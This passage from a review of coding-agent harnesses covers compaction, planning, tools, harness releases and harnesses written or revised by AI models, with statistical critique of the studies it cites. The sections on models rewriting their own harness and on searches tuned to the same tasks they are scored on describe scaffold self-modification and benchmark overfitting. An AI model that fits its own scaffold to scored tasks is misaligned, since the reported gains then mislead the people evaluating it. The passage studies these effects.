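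Without compaction, scores at the smallest window were a very misleading measure of the models' ability. Nemotron 550B scored 6.4%, the lowest of the four, while the 30B model from the same family scored 9.4%. Staged compaction raised Nemotron 550B's score to 55.6%. It also brought Mistral to 63.8%, less than 4 points below Mistral's score with a window four times as large and no compaction. Lewis found a smaller recovery, perhaps because that test used a smaller window and a short time limit, and left the model's own replies untouched.

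For someone improving an existing harness, the +51.2 overstates what is left to gain, since many harnesses already compact the history in some way. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found methods ranging from no history management to letting the model decide when to condense its history, as Cline does. Mini-SWE-agent removes nothing from the history and still tied with Claude Code in Liu and Han's comparison, which is less surprising if few of those runs filled their context windows.

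### Deleting or summarising

The models solve about the same number of tasks under all four compaction policies. With the smallest window on Verified, the average share solved across the four models ranges from 44.9% with deletion to 46.3% with summaries. The policies differ more in cost. Nemotron 550B cost $2.57 per task with deletion, $1.45 with staged compaction and $1.25 with summaries. Across all models and tasks, staged compaction had the lowest average cost at every window size, because early deletion often makes a summary unnecessary.

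Fan and colleagues detected no difference from adding the recall tool to deletion. Scores rose in 15 comparisons, fell in 14 and stayed the same in three. In most settings, the models never used the tool. Nemotron 30B used it most, about 4.3 times per task on Terminal-Bench with the smallest window, and scored 3.4 points lower there than with deletion alone. Models can usually reread a file or rerun a command instead.

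Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found in *The Complexity Trap* that deleting old tool output works about as well as using summaries. Tool output made up around 84% of an average turn in SWE-agent, so removing it frees most of the space. They kept the last ten tool results and tested two open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified. With a 256,000-token context window, Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 53.4% of tasks with the full history, 54.8% with deletion and 53.8% with summaries. The cost per task fell from $1.29 with the full history to $0.61 with deletion and $0.64 with summaries. Neither method changed Qwen3-32B's pass rate by more than chance would explain.

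Compaction can hurt performance. With thinking mode on, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model with a million-token window, fell from 40.4% to 36.4% with deletion and to 31.4% with summaries. The right settings also depend on the rest of the harness. Keeping ten results worked well in SWE-agent, but in OpenHands the pass rate dropped sharply until Lindenbauer and colleagues raised the number to 58. They suspect this is because OpenHands keeps failed retries in the history, while SWE-agent removes those caused by syntax errors.

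They also tried deleting first and summarising later. On 50 tasks, the combination cost 7% less than deleting alone and 11% less than summarising alone, which is consistent with the result for staged compaction a year later.

### A plan that stays in view

In the planning setting, the model keeps a to-do list through a special tool. Before the first action, the harness reminds the model to write the list, then shows it the current version before every turn.

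A plan helped Nemotron 30B keep working. Without one, half of its runs on Verified lasted five turns or fewer, and 68.6% ended without an edit to the code. With a plan, the median rose to 40 turns and the share without an edit fell to 27.8%. The 120B model showed no such benefit, and its runs ended without an edit more often with a plan (24.4%) than without one (15.6%).

The two strongest models, Nemotron 550B and Mistral, seldom gave up early, and the plan mainly cut their costs. Nemotron's median run on Verified shortened from 108 turns to 74, mostly because the model tested less after its edits. Its cost fell by 30%, and Mistral's fell by 32%. Their pass rates were slightly lower with the plan, but by no more than chance would explain.

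### Predefined tools or only bash

The predefined tools can read, write, edit, list and search files, and fetch web pages. Bash is available in both settings. Taking the other tools away hurt Nemotron 30B because it kept calling them. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such a call, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. A harness that answered these calls with a clear error might have saved some of the runs, so the 10-point loss is partly due to how this harness handles unknown tools.

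Nemotron 550B did better with bash alone, gaining 3.6 points on Verified at less than half the cost. It combined several operations in one command, and its largest edit in a typical task grew from 18 lines to 54.

Without the predefined tools, Mistral scored 23.2 points lower on Verified but 6.7 points higher on Terminal-Bench. Even with every tool available, it used bash for 71.9% of its actions on Terminal-Bench, compared with 40.4% on Verified. With bash alone on Verified, it ended a third of its runs without editing a file.

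Fan and colleagues had an AI model label the turns in each run, and its labels matched human ones about 94% of the time. From these labels, the pass rate on Verified separates into the share of runs that edited the code and the share of those that were correct, assuming that a run without an edit always fails:

| Model | Setting | Runs that edited code | Correct among those | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
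| Nemotron 30B | Plan and predefined tools | 72.2% | 35% | 25.2% |
| Nemotron 30B | No plan | 31.4% | 43% | 13.6% |
| Nemotron 30B | Bash only | 24.6% | 41% | 10.2% |
| Mistral 128B | Plan and predefined tools | 98.8% | 69% | 68.6% |
| Mistral 128B | Bash only | 67.2% | 68% | 45.4% |

Mistral's edits were about equally good with and without the predefined tools, and nearly all of the 23-point gap comes from runs that never changed the code. A smaller share of Nemotron 30B's edits are correct when it has both a plan and tools, probably because it then makes edits in more runs, including some on harder tasks.

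This comparison varies more than the list of tools. The predefined editing tools also check Python code for errors after each edit and block changes to files the model hasn't read, while Bash edits have neither safeguard. The web tool also complicates the comparison because it could allow leakage, even though the researchers excluded web search.

### Effects in combination

Neither of the two main studies measures the effect of loop detection on its own. Fan and colleagues left it on in every setting. Their harness gives a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures. Lewis proposes testing whether these reminders help by switching off only the detector's responses.

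*Beyond the Model* (2026) found that several components together gained more than any one of them but less than the sum of their individual gains, as would be expected if different components often fix the same failing runs. Fan and colleagues tested planning and tools only with staged compaction and the largest context window, so the effects of planning and tools with a smaller window are unknown.

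The table below lists each mechanism and its effect in points. It includes two faults from the earlier harness comparisons, patch delivery and output limits.

| Mechanism | Failure it removes | When it helps | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | The run fills the window before the model has fixed anything | The window is small for the task | +12 to +51 at 32,000 tokens and 0 to +6 at 128,000 on Verified (Fan and colleagues) |
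| Shortening, detector and command safeguards together | Overflow, repeated work and badly formed commands | The window is small for the task | +17 at 20,480 tokens and −1 at 262,144 on Verified (Lewis) |
| Recall of deleted text | The model can no longer see a detail it needs | No clear case so far | −0.4 on average (Fan and colleagues) |
| Loop detection | The model repeats a failing action | Unknown | Not measured separately |
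| Written plan | The model stops before editing | Weak models; it lowers costs for strong ones | +12 for Nemotron 30B, −3 to 0 for the others on Verified (Fan and colleagues) |
| Predefined tools | The model calls missing tools or never edits a file | Models that work poorly through bash | +15 for Nemotron 30B, +23 for Mistral, −4 for Nemotron 550B on Verified (Fan and colleagues) |
| Syntax check on edits | One bad edit leads to more | Shown only for GPT-4 Turbo, and possibly chance | +3 (Yang and colleagues) |
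| Export of the patch from Git | The grader can't apply a correct fix | The model would otherwise write the patch by hand | At least 42 of the 52 points gained in Claw-SWE-Bench |
| Continuing after an output limit | The run ends while the model is still reasoning | Models that reason at length | +4 on 41 previously failed tasks, possibly chance (Liu and Han) |

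## One frozen model run through successive harness releases

Ablations test parts of a harness that researchers think might affect the score. Real harnesses also change for many other reasons, and users get all the changes in an update at once. Testing whether an unchanged model does better as a harness develops therefore requires running it in successive releases. Ben Sghaier and colleagues did this with Qwen Code and found no clear improvement across 35 releases, though their test was too small to rule out a modest one.

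### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

The researchers served Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct on their own hardware and ran it in harness releases v0.0.10 to v0.10.3 on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Annotators had estimated that 20 of the tasks would take an engineer under 15 minutes, 25 would take up to an hour and five would take one to four hours. The model attempted every task twice in each release, for a total of 3,500 attempts, each limited to 600 seconds.

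The pass rate averaged 30.5% across releases and ranged from 23% to 39%. One of the earliest releases, v0.0.14, had the highest rate. Pass rates showed no significant trend over successive releases (rank correlation 0.208, p = 0.231). Token use clearly increased (correlation 0.743), from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the increase to an opening prompt that grew by 8% and to runs that took 18% more turns. These two changes probably explain only part of it. If the opening prompt has $P$ tokens and each turn adds $g$ more, a run of $n$ turns sends the model about

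$$nP + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. Raising $P$ by 8% and $n$ by 18% increases the first term by 27% and the second by about 40%, while actual use rose by 71%. Later releases probably also added more text per turn, such as longer tool results, or let a few runs grow very long.

### Two expensive updates

Ben Sghaier and colleagues looked closely at two updates that raised token use sharply:

| Release | Pass rate | Tokens per task | Tool calls per task |
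|---|---|---|---|
| v0.1.4 | 26% | 216,600 | 7.3 |
| v0.1.5 | 26% | 329,900 | 10.6 |
| v0.2.3 | 26% | 259,000 | 9.2 |
| v0.3.0 | 33% | 599,600 | 10.6 |

Version 0.1.5 came out one day after v0.1.4. Its changes included rewritten tools for searching a repository and different formatting of tool output for the model. Token use rose by 52% and the pass rate stayed the same.

The pass rate rose by 7 points with the update to v0.3.0. Token use more than doubled, although the model made only 15% more tool calls. The update's largest change added 14,550 lines to restructure how the program streams input and output. Another added support for other languages, which put extra text into the system prompt. Neither was meant to help the model fix bugs. Nobody tested the changes one at a time, so the cause of the improvement is unknown.

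Qwen Code has more than 300 automated tests, and both updates passed them. None of the tests runs the agent on a benchmark or checks how many tokens it uses. Developers who don't measure the pass rate before a release can't reject updates that lower it, so the flat trend isn't very surprising.

### Which changes went with regressions

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also sorted the changed code into ten components and looked for links with the results. They identify two high-risk components: the LLM Provider, which communicates with the model, and context management. The pass rate tended to fall when the LLM Provider gained more lines relative to those it lost (ρ = −0.336, p = 0.049). Added context management code was associated with higher token use, but not with a lower pass rate.

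The evidence for both links is weak. Ten components, nine measures of change and three outcomes allow up to 270 correlations, of which about 13 would fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The paper lists five correlations in one analysis and six in another. It describes its p-values as corrected for the number of tests, but a correlation of 0.336 across 35 releases gives p = 0.049 before any correction.

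The paper also gives inconsistent figures for its main example of an LLM Provider regression. It reports that the pass rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5% when version 0.5.0 changed the code that translates the model's tool calls, but elsewhere it gives 27% for that version. The 27% is more likely to be right, because the average of two runs of 50 tasks has to be a whole percentage. A mistake in translating tool calls could lower a score, but this example doesn't show that it did.

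The result was slightly stronger for characteristics of a whole release. Releases with a larger share of code for new features tended to have higher pass rates (ρ = 0.438) and use more tokens. But when Ben Sghaier and colleagues compared each release with the one before it, none of their 22 measures correlated with the change in pass rate.

### How large a gain the study could miss

Two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks. This rate is twice the average variance of a single attempt. That variance is therefore 0.0615, and a score based on 100 attempts has a standard deviation of

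$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.0615}{100}} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}.$$

Luck alone would spread the scores of 35 equally good releases over about $4.2\sigma$, or 10 points, on average. The actual scores spanned 16 points, so some releases were probably better than others. Single updates are harder to judge. According to the paper, the largest rise from one release to the next was from 27% to 34% at v0.5.1, but luck alone would produce a largest rise of about 7 points among 34 updates.

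That release also changed the default sampling settings, which the study took from the harness, so sampling was not constant across the 35 releases. Such changes can matter, since Bjarnason and colleagues found an 11-point effect from temperature.

A steady rise over many releases is easier to detect than a single jump. If the scores scatter around a straight line with standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the estimated rise from first release to last is about

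$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{rise}} \approx s\sqrt{\frac{12}{n}}.$$

A 16-point span implies that $s$ is about 3.8 points, so with $n = 35$ the standard error on the estimated rise is 2.2 points. The study would then detect a true rise of 6 points four times in five, but a rise of 3 points only about one time in four. Treated as an ordinary linear correlation, 0.208 corresponds to a rise of about 3 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 7. The results are therefore consistent with anything from a slight decline to a useful gain, but not with the gap of 20 points or more that separates some good and bad harnesses.

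The design may also have hidden gains that users would notice:

- The 600-second limit probably penalised later releases, because their runs took more turns. Depending on the release, the agent produced a patch on 52 to 94% of tasks, and runs that ran out of time may account for many of the missing patches. The study doesn't report how many runs reached the limit. Claw-SWE-Bench allowed an hour.
- Only five of the 50 tasks were expected to take more than an hour. Better compaction helps most when a run fills the context window, which short tasks seldom do.
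- The eight stable releases before v0.0.10 could not connect to a local model, or lacked the necessary logs, so the study left them out. If a new harness improves fastest in its first weeks, the study missed that period. It also excluded v0.0.11, in which a bug made most tools unavailable.

The releases cover only a few months, and Qwen Code is one harness. OpenHands or SWE-agent might have a different history over two years.

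### Few tests of older models

A more direct test of durability would run an open-weight model from 2024, such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5 or DeepSeek-V3, in both a harness from the same period and a current one. Such comparisons seem scarce. Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe their study as the first controlled one to follow a harness across releases. Epoch AI's re-evaluation after its 2026 upgrade doesn't isolate the harness's effect, because other things changed too.

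In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) report a small before-and-after test with Claude Code. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on transcripts from release 2.0.76, then ran the resulting model in that release and in the later 2.1.73. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 52.8% in the older release and 54.6% in the newer one. When the model first wrote a plan, the scores were 55.8% and 57.2%. These gains of nine and seven tasks out of 500 are well within the range of chance. Still, the results suggest that a model can keep working after an update to the harness it trained in, even though the newer release changed the tool definitions.

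The missing experiment is feasible, since anyone can still download the old weights, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues installed all 35 old harness releases from a public package registry. It would need several hundred tasks, run without network access.

### Models trained for a different harness

A better harness may still suit an old model badly. During training, a model learns particular tool names, call formats and habits such as when to plan, and these stay in the weights after harness developers adopt other conventions. For example, gpt-oss-120b kept making apply_patch calls in mini-SWE-agent.

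Thangarajah and colleagues measured the effect with four models that other teams had fine-tuned for coding, along with the models they started from. SWE-Lego and the Nebius model trained on transcripts from OpenHands, while the other two trained on different data. The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
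| Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning | 29.0% | 8.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 37.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 26.4% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 15.6% | 50.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before fine-tuning | 25.2% | 14.0% | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 20.4% | 46.0% | 35.8% |

The Nebius model lost 29 points when moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego's 44-point loss in OpenCode had a simpler cause. OpenCode could not read its tool calls, so most runs contained no usable action. SERA and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code, which assumed a longer context window than the models were trained with. The table gives their scores after a fix.

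Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes these differences, because the models' scores varied less before it. The variation was smaller in points, but even without fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B lost nearly three quarters of its score between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent. Most of the OpenHands scores are published figures that the team did not rerun, so some of the gaps may come from other differences in set-up.

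Fine-tuning also helped outside the training harness. In only one case in the table, SWE-Lego in OpenCode, did a fine-tuned model do worse than its starting model. SWE-Lego gained 30 points over Qwen3-32B in mini-SWE-agent, more than the 24 it gained in OpenHands. By contrast, the team's own fine-tuned model gained 10.0 points in Claude Code, where it had trained, but only 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode.

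### Knowing the task and operating the harness

A low score in an unfamiliar harness can mean that the model doesn't know how to solve the task, or that it can't carry out a solution with those tools. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by training Qwen3-4B on two kinds of transcript. Some showed successful solutions in other harnesses, and others came from the target harness but had instructions that already listed the steps. The second kind therefore taught the model little beyond how to use the tools.

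On a test of function calls over several turns, the model scored 8.5% after training on solutions from other harnesses, 32.5% after practice with the target harness, and 58.8% after both. A poor fit with the harness can therefore hide much of what a model has already learned about the tasks. This model is small, and stronger ones may adapt more easily.

Training inside a harness can repair a poor fit. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, put a proxy between unmodified harnesses and Qwen3.5-4B, recorded what the model wrote and used reinforcement learning to reward successful runs. They trained a separate copy in each harness on 293 tasks, then tested it in the same harness on SWE-bench Verified:

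| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the large gain in Codex to its unfamiliar tools and format, and the small gain in Qwen Code to the model already fitting that harness well. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the model started at almost the same level in Pi as in Qwen Code and gained 6 points there. Even after training, the copy in Codex scored lower than the untrained model did in any of the other three harnesses.

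Hugging Face's *Introducing harness adapters* (2026) extends this approach to Qwen3.8-27B. Hugging Face trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that runs alongside the original ones, for each of three harnesses. These adapters are unrelated to those that connect harnesses to benchmarks. らぼまる's *Hugging Face、Qwen3.8-27Bハーネス別LoRAアダプター公開* (2026), a Japanese news item, quotes a rise from 39% to 55% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Pi. 林's *Hugging Face推微調技術 開源模型解題率飆破六成* (2026), a Taiwanese report, gives a rise from 39.2% to 64.7% on SWE-bench Pro.

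The original weights stay frozen, but the extra weights change how the model behaves. These gains, like Polar's, therefore don't come from the harness alone. Anyone with the published weights can still pursue them, so a model can perform better in new harnesses in ways that a test with frozen weights would not capture.

A close fit with the developer's harness doesn't always help. Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in four harnesses, and on two of their three benchmarks it scored lowest in DeepSeek's own. On TUA-Bench, a set of terminal tasks, it scored 51.9 in DeepSeek's harness and 62.6 in openJiuwen.

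Harness developers can also fix a poor fit without changing the model's weights. Mavrin did this for gpt-oss-20b by restoring the tools and message format from its training. A parser that accepted SWE-Lego's tool calls would probably recover much of the performance it loses in OpenCode. So an old model may gain little from a general update to a popular harness and much more from a harness adapted to it.

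## Harnesses written and tuned by AI models

A harness is ordinary code, so a coding agent can write one. Since early 2026, several teams have automated this. A program runs a harness on a set of tasks, a model reads the logs and rewrites the code, and the cycle repeats. With frozen open-weight models, the resulting harnesses have changed scores on new tasks by about zero to 32 points. The largest gains came when a stronger model wrote a harness for one narrow kind of task.

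### The search loop

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 as the proposer, the agent that writes new harnesses. A different model works inside those harnesses, and its weights stay frozen. A search goes like this:

1. The program runs a few existing harnesses with the frozen model on the search set, the tasks set aside for tuning. It saves each harness's code, scores and full logs in a folder.
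2. The proposer looks through the folders for reasons why runs failed.
3. It writes one or more new harnesses, each a single Python file.
4. The program checks that each new file works, runs it on the search set and saves the results in another folder.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.
6. The program runs the best harnesses on the test set, which the proposer has never seen.

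Meta-Harness keeps every candidate, whereas many search methods keep only those that score best. The proposer can therefore return to an old version or work out which of two changes made the results worse. One evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of logs, so the proposer searches the folders with ordinary shell commands. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round.

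In a search for a text classification harness, the best candidate scored 56.7% on the search set when the proposer had the full logs. The best candidate scored 41.3% when the proposer had only code and scores, and 38.7% when it also had summaries of the runs.

### Meta-Harness on new tasks

The classification experiment used gpt-oss-120b as the frozen model. The model receives labelled examples one at a time and then labels new ones, while the harness controls what it stores and shows the model. The search tried 40 candidate harnesses on three datasets. On the test sets, the chosen harness averaged 48.6% accuracy, against 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed harness. Most of the 7.7-point gain comes from one dataset, in which the model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions. Accuracy there was 45%, against 29% with ACE. On a chemistry dataset, the new harness scored 2 points lower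 than ACE.

On nine datasets not used in the search, the harness still led ACE, but the lead shrank to 2.9 points (73.1% against 70.2%).

In a second experiment, the harness helps a model with olympiad mathematics by looking up examples in a collection of more than 500,000 solved problems. Lee and colleagues searched for a harness using 250 problems, used gpt-oss-20b to choose among 109 candidates, and tested the winner on 200 new problems. The model scored 47.6% without any lookup and 50.6% with the new harness. Because the collection is outside help, the fairer baseline is a standard keyword search of the same collection, which scored 48.9%, 1.7 points below the new harness. Four closed models that were not used in the search also did better with the harness than without lookup.

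Neither experiment tests an agent on a long task. Lee and colleagues did that on Terminal-Bench 2, but they used only closed models and searched for a harness on the same 89 tasks for which they reported results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% with the harness the search found, compared with 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA, one of the two harnesses the search started from. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37.6%, compared with 33.7%.

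### Searching and scoring on the same tasks

Lee and colleagues argue that 89 tasks are too few to split, and they checked the new code for text copied from particular tasks. Such a check can catch a memorised answer, but not general-looking rules that happen to suit these 89 tasks.

The score of a harness $h$ on its search set $S$ has three parts:

$$\hat p_S(h) = p(h) + a_S(h) + \varepsilon.$$

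Here $p(h)$ is the pass rate on new tasks of the same kind, $a_S(h)$ is the extra pass rate from fitting the tasks used in the search, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation between runs. A search that picks the highest $\hat p_S$ tends to pick harnesses with a high $a_S$ and a high $\varepsilon$. Rerunning the chosen harness on the same tasks removes the advantage it got from chance, but removing $a_S$ requires new tasks.

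A search that tries many harnesses and keeps the best can appear to make a lot of progress by luck alone. Suppose, as before, that 40% of the tasks are coin flips. The score from one run of 89 tasks then has a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The best of 60 equally good harnesses will on average score about 2.3 standard deviations above their true pass rate, an apparent gain of nearly 8 points. Meta-Harness's scores in Claw-SWE-Bench need similar caution, because its search used feedback from the 350 test tasks.

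In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' improvements to their own harnesses carry over to new tasks. Three closed models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini) each started with a bash-only harness and revised it for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. When the harnesses were revised and scored on the same 89 tasks, the average pass rate rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. The team then split the tasks, using 45 to revise the harnesses, 10 to choose a version and 34 to test it. On those 34 tasks, the average pass rate was 63.2% both before and after the revisions.

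This doesn't prove that the search was worthless, since it lasted only five rounds and, with 34 tasks and two runs per model, luck could shift the average difference by about 6 points either way. But the search also did worse than a much simpler way of using five runs per task. With no test results to guide it, the evolved harness averaged 67.4% on the full benchmark, while five attempts in the original harness, with the model choosing its favourite, averaged 72.3%.

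### Models that rewrite their own harness

A frozen model could in principle keep improving the code around it without help. The largest controlled test of this idea is *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026). It uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win.

Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. If the human baseline for a level is $b$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the level scores about $100(b/a)^2$, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns about a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more.

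The study covers seven closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort. In each of these nine settings, the model built a harness from scratch three times. It revised each harness twice, each time after receiving the code, logs and scores from five development games. This produced 27 histories with three versions each. Lehmann and Vahdati ran all 81 versions on the five development games and on 20 others that the models got no feedback from, for 2,025 evaluations.

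After two revisions, the average score had risen by 8.4 points on the five development games but by only 2.8 points on the held-out games (95% interval −1.44 to 7.35). The two sets started out about equally hard, with average scores of 26.1 and 24.5. Every history ended with its second revision, so the gains were not inflated by picking the luckiest of many candidates. The 5.6-point difference therefore mostly reflects changes that suited the development games and did not carry over to the held-out ones.

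The average also obscures large gains and losses. Of the 27 final harnesses, 15 scored higher than the first version on the held-out games and 12 scored lower. One harness built by GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 20 to 54, while another fell from 44 to 22 after the model cut its cost per game from $31 to $7. Some of the smaller changes are noise, because ten runs of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of 4 points.

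The models were bad at deciding when to stop revising. They could have kept the previous version, but each of the 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines. Choosing the version from each revision history that did best on the development games would have given a held-out gain of 4.5 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.7. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. But it takes almost no extra work to apply, and any serious search would include something like it.

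Claude Opus 5 scores 100 on the same 20 games in Tycho, a harness developed with human guidance. It averaged 40 in the harnesses it wrote for itself, at the same reasoning effort. The comparison somewhat favors Tycho, because its developers chose among versions using all 25 public games, and because it makes about 600 model calls per game, compared with 18 for the self-written harnesses. Even so, the model evidently missed most of the possible improvement in two rounds of revising its own harnesses.

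Models seem to gain more from revising their own harness when they do it during the task and the result doesn't have to work elsewhere. Wang and colleagues let models change their memory, written instructions and tools while playing each ARC-AGI-3 game, with a limit of 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5, up from 43.3 with a fixed harness. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2, and one of the tools it wrote lists what changed between two screens. Live-SWE-agent applies a similar idea to coding. It starts as mini-SWE-agent, and the model writes new tools while working on an issue.

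The games give constant feedback, and nobody had built these tools for the models beforehand. Wang and colleagues suggest that there is less to gain on Terminal-Bench, because a shell and a short prompt are already enough for most of the tasks the models can solve.

### Stronger models that write for weaker ones

Old weights can also benefit from a harness written by a newer model. This matters more for published models, because their weights stay the same while newer models keep improving. It has already happened on a small scale. Opus 4.6 came out about six months after gpt-oss-120b and later wrote a classification harness for it.

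The clearest results come from *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026), in which Kimi K3 wrote harnesses for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model released about five months earlier. In each of three rounds, up to ten copies of Kimi K3 read the logs of failed training tasks and proposed changes. A main agent merged the proposals and reran the failed tasks. It was told not to add anything specific to a single task, such as an answer or a file name.

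One of the three kinds of task uses chemical reactions from US patents (USPTO). The model sees a molecule and has to name the starting materials that would produce it in one step. Ye and colleagues used 500 of these problems for the search and 100 different ones for the test. They also gave the harness to models that it wasn't written for. The table shows the scores in a bash-only harness and then in the evolved one:

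| Model | Chemistry | AppWorld | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% → 38% | 26.8% → 48.2% | 31% → 39% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16% → 48% | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% → 58% | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31% → 56% | 75.0% → 91.1% | 76% → 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 50% → 66% | 96.4% → 94.6% | 83% → 84% |

AppWorld tests how well an agent uses simulated apps, and a scenario counts only if the agent completes all three of its tasks. Each figure comes from a single run, but with 100 problems a gap of about 13 points is enough to rule out chance. The chemistry gains for the open models are all about twice that size. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better in the evolved harness than GPT-5.6 Sol did with bash alone.

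The contents of the chemistry harness explain a good part of this. Kimi K3 wrote a tool that lists possible sets of starting materials and another that checks whether a written formula describes a real molecule. The harness also holds back the final answer until the tested model has checked it. Kimi K3 takes no part in the test runs, so these count as harness-only gains. But the tested model no longer solves the problem alone, because the harness code does some of the chemistry.

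That also limits how useful such a harness is for other kinds of task. Averaged over the three kinds of task, Qwen3.5-9B scored 23.3% with bash alone and 41.7% in the harnesses written for each kind. It scored only 15.9% in Claude Code, which is much more elaborate but has no chemistry tools. An old model may therefore gain a lot from a harness that a newer model writes for a particular kind of task, but little from using that harness on other kinds.

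Ye and colleagues also had a second copy of the same model read the evolved material and correct each step before the harness carried it out. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this raised the spreadsheet score to 86%, whereas the ordinary evolved harness had added only one point. The method takes at least two model calls per step, and on chemistry it more than doubled the running time. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the corrections lowered the chemistry score to 36%, from 48% without the second copy.

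### Moving a tuned harness to other models

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoHarness*, ran a search with the closed GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench and then used the result with other models. The harness carries a record of past runs. Before each new task, it looks up similar tasks that went well or badly and adjusts its own settings, without seeing any test results. On 18 held-out tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 72.2% to 80.6%. Three open models also improved with no further search:

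| Model | Base harness | MemoHarness | Gain in tasks out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 50.0% | 73.3% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 44.4% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 44.4% | 52.8% | 1.5 |

The last column shows how little data there is. If two equally good harnesses were run once each, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 10 points from chance alone. Huang and colleagues averaged repeated runs, which reduces this noise, but they give no confidence intervals. Scores rose for all six models they moved the harness to, which is better evidence than any single gain.

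The harness helped less on other kinds of work. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the version tuned on Terminal-Bench raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 70.6% to 76.5%. Versions tuned on financial questions or programming contests still scored 70.6%.

### How much the writer matters

If newer models write much better harnesses, an old model's scores could keep rising for years. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by separately varying the model that writes the harness and the model that uses it. After each batch of tasks, the writer model reads the transcripts and updates a collection of written instructions, called skills, which the agent can load in later batches. Each attempt is scored before the writer sees it, so skills drawn from a task can't raise the score on that same task, although later tasks may come from the same software projects.

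On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B rose from 20.7% to 40.0%, gpt-oss-120b from 26.2% to 42.0%, and Qwen3-32B from 3.6% to 8.0%. The improved scores are slightly too high because they use the best of three harness writers for each model. The improved score for gpt-oss-120b is still 20 points below the one OpenAI published.

The choice of which model wrote the harness updates made little difference. Across seven writers, from Qwen3.5-9B to Claude Opus 4.6, the average gain varied by at most 3.1 points on any of three benchmarks. In one task, Qwen3.5-9B and Opus wrote instructions with the same steps in the same order, and either version let the agent fix the same mistake. Qwen3-235B was also one of the seven writers, and its score on a test of tool use varied by at most 5.1 points depending on which model wrote the updates. This is one of the few measurements of an open model that include updates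 the model wrote itself.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, found the opposite. They gave various models 195 examples and asked them to build a harness to help the closed GPT-5.4-mini answer questions about what people in a story know, believe or want. The best harness raised the average score on the hidden test from 49% to 91%. The same builder produced better harnesses when set to reason for longer.

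The studies probably disagree because they let the writer change different things. Lin and colleagues mostly allowed written advice, which a weak writer can extract from a transcript almost as well as a strong one. Qian and colleagues allowed any code, and the best builders wrote programs that did much of the reasoning. For one of the four question sets, these builders found rules that work out the answers. A stronger writer can contribute much more when the harness can do part of the task.

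In the ARC-AGI-3 study, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna scored under 5 points in the harnesses they built for themselves. Lehmann and Vahdati then had them play in harnesses built by the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, and their scores did not improve.

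## Weak and strong models compared: where gains shrink and where they grow

Weakness alone doesn't determine how much a model gains from a harness. Among weak models given a harness built by a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna gained nothing, while Qwen3.5-9B tripled its chemistry score.

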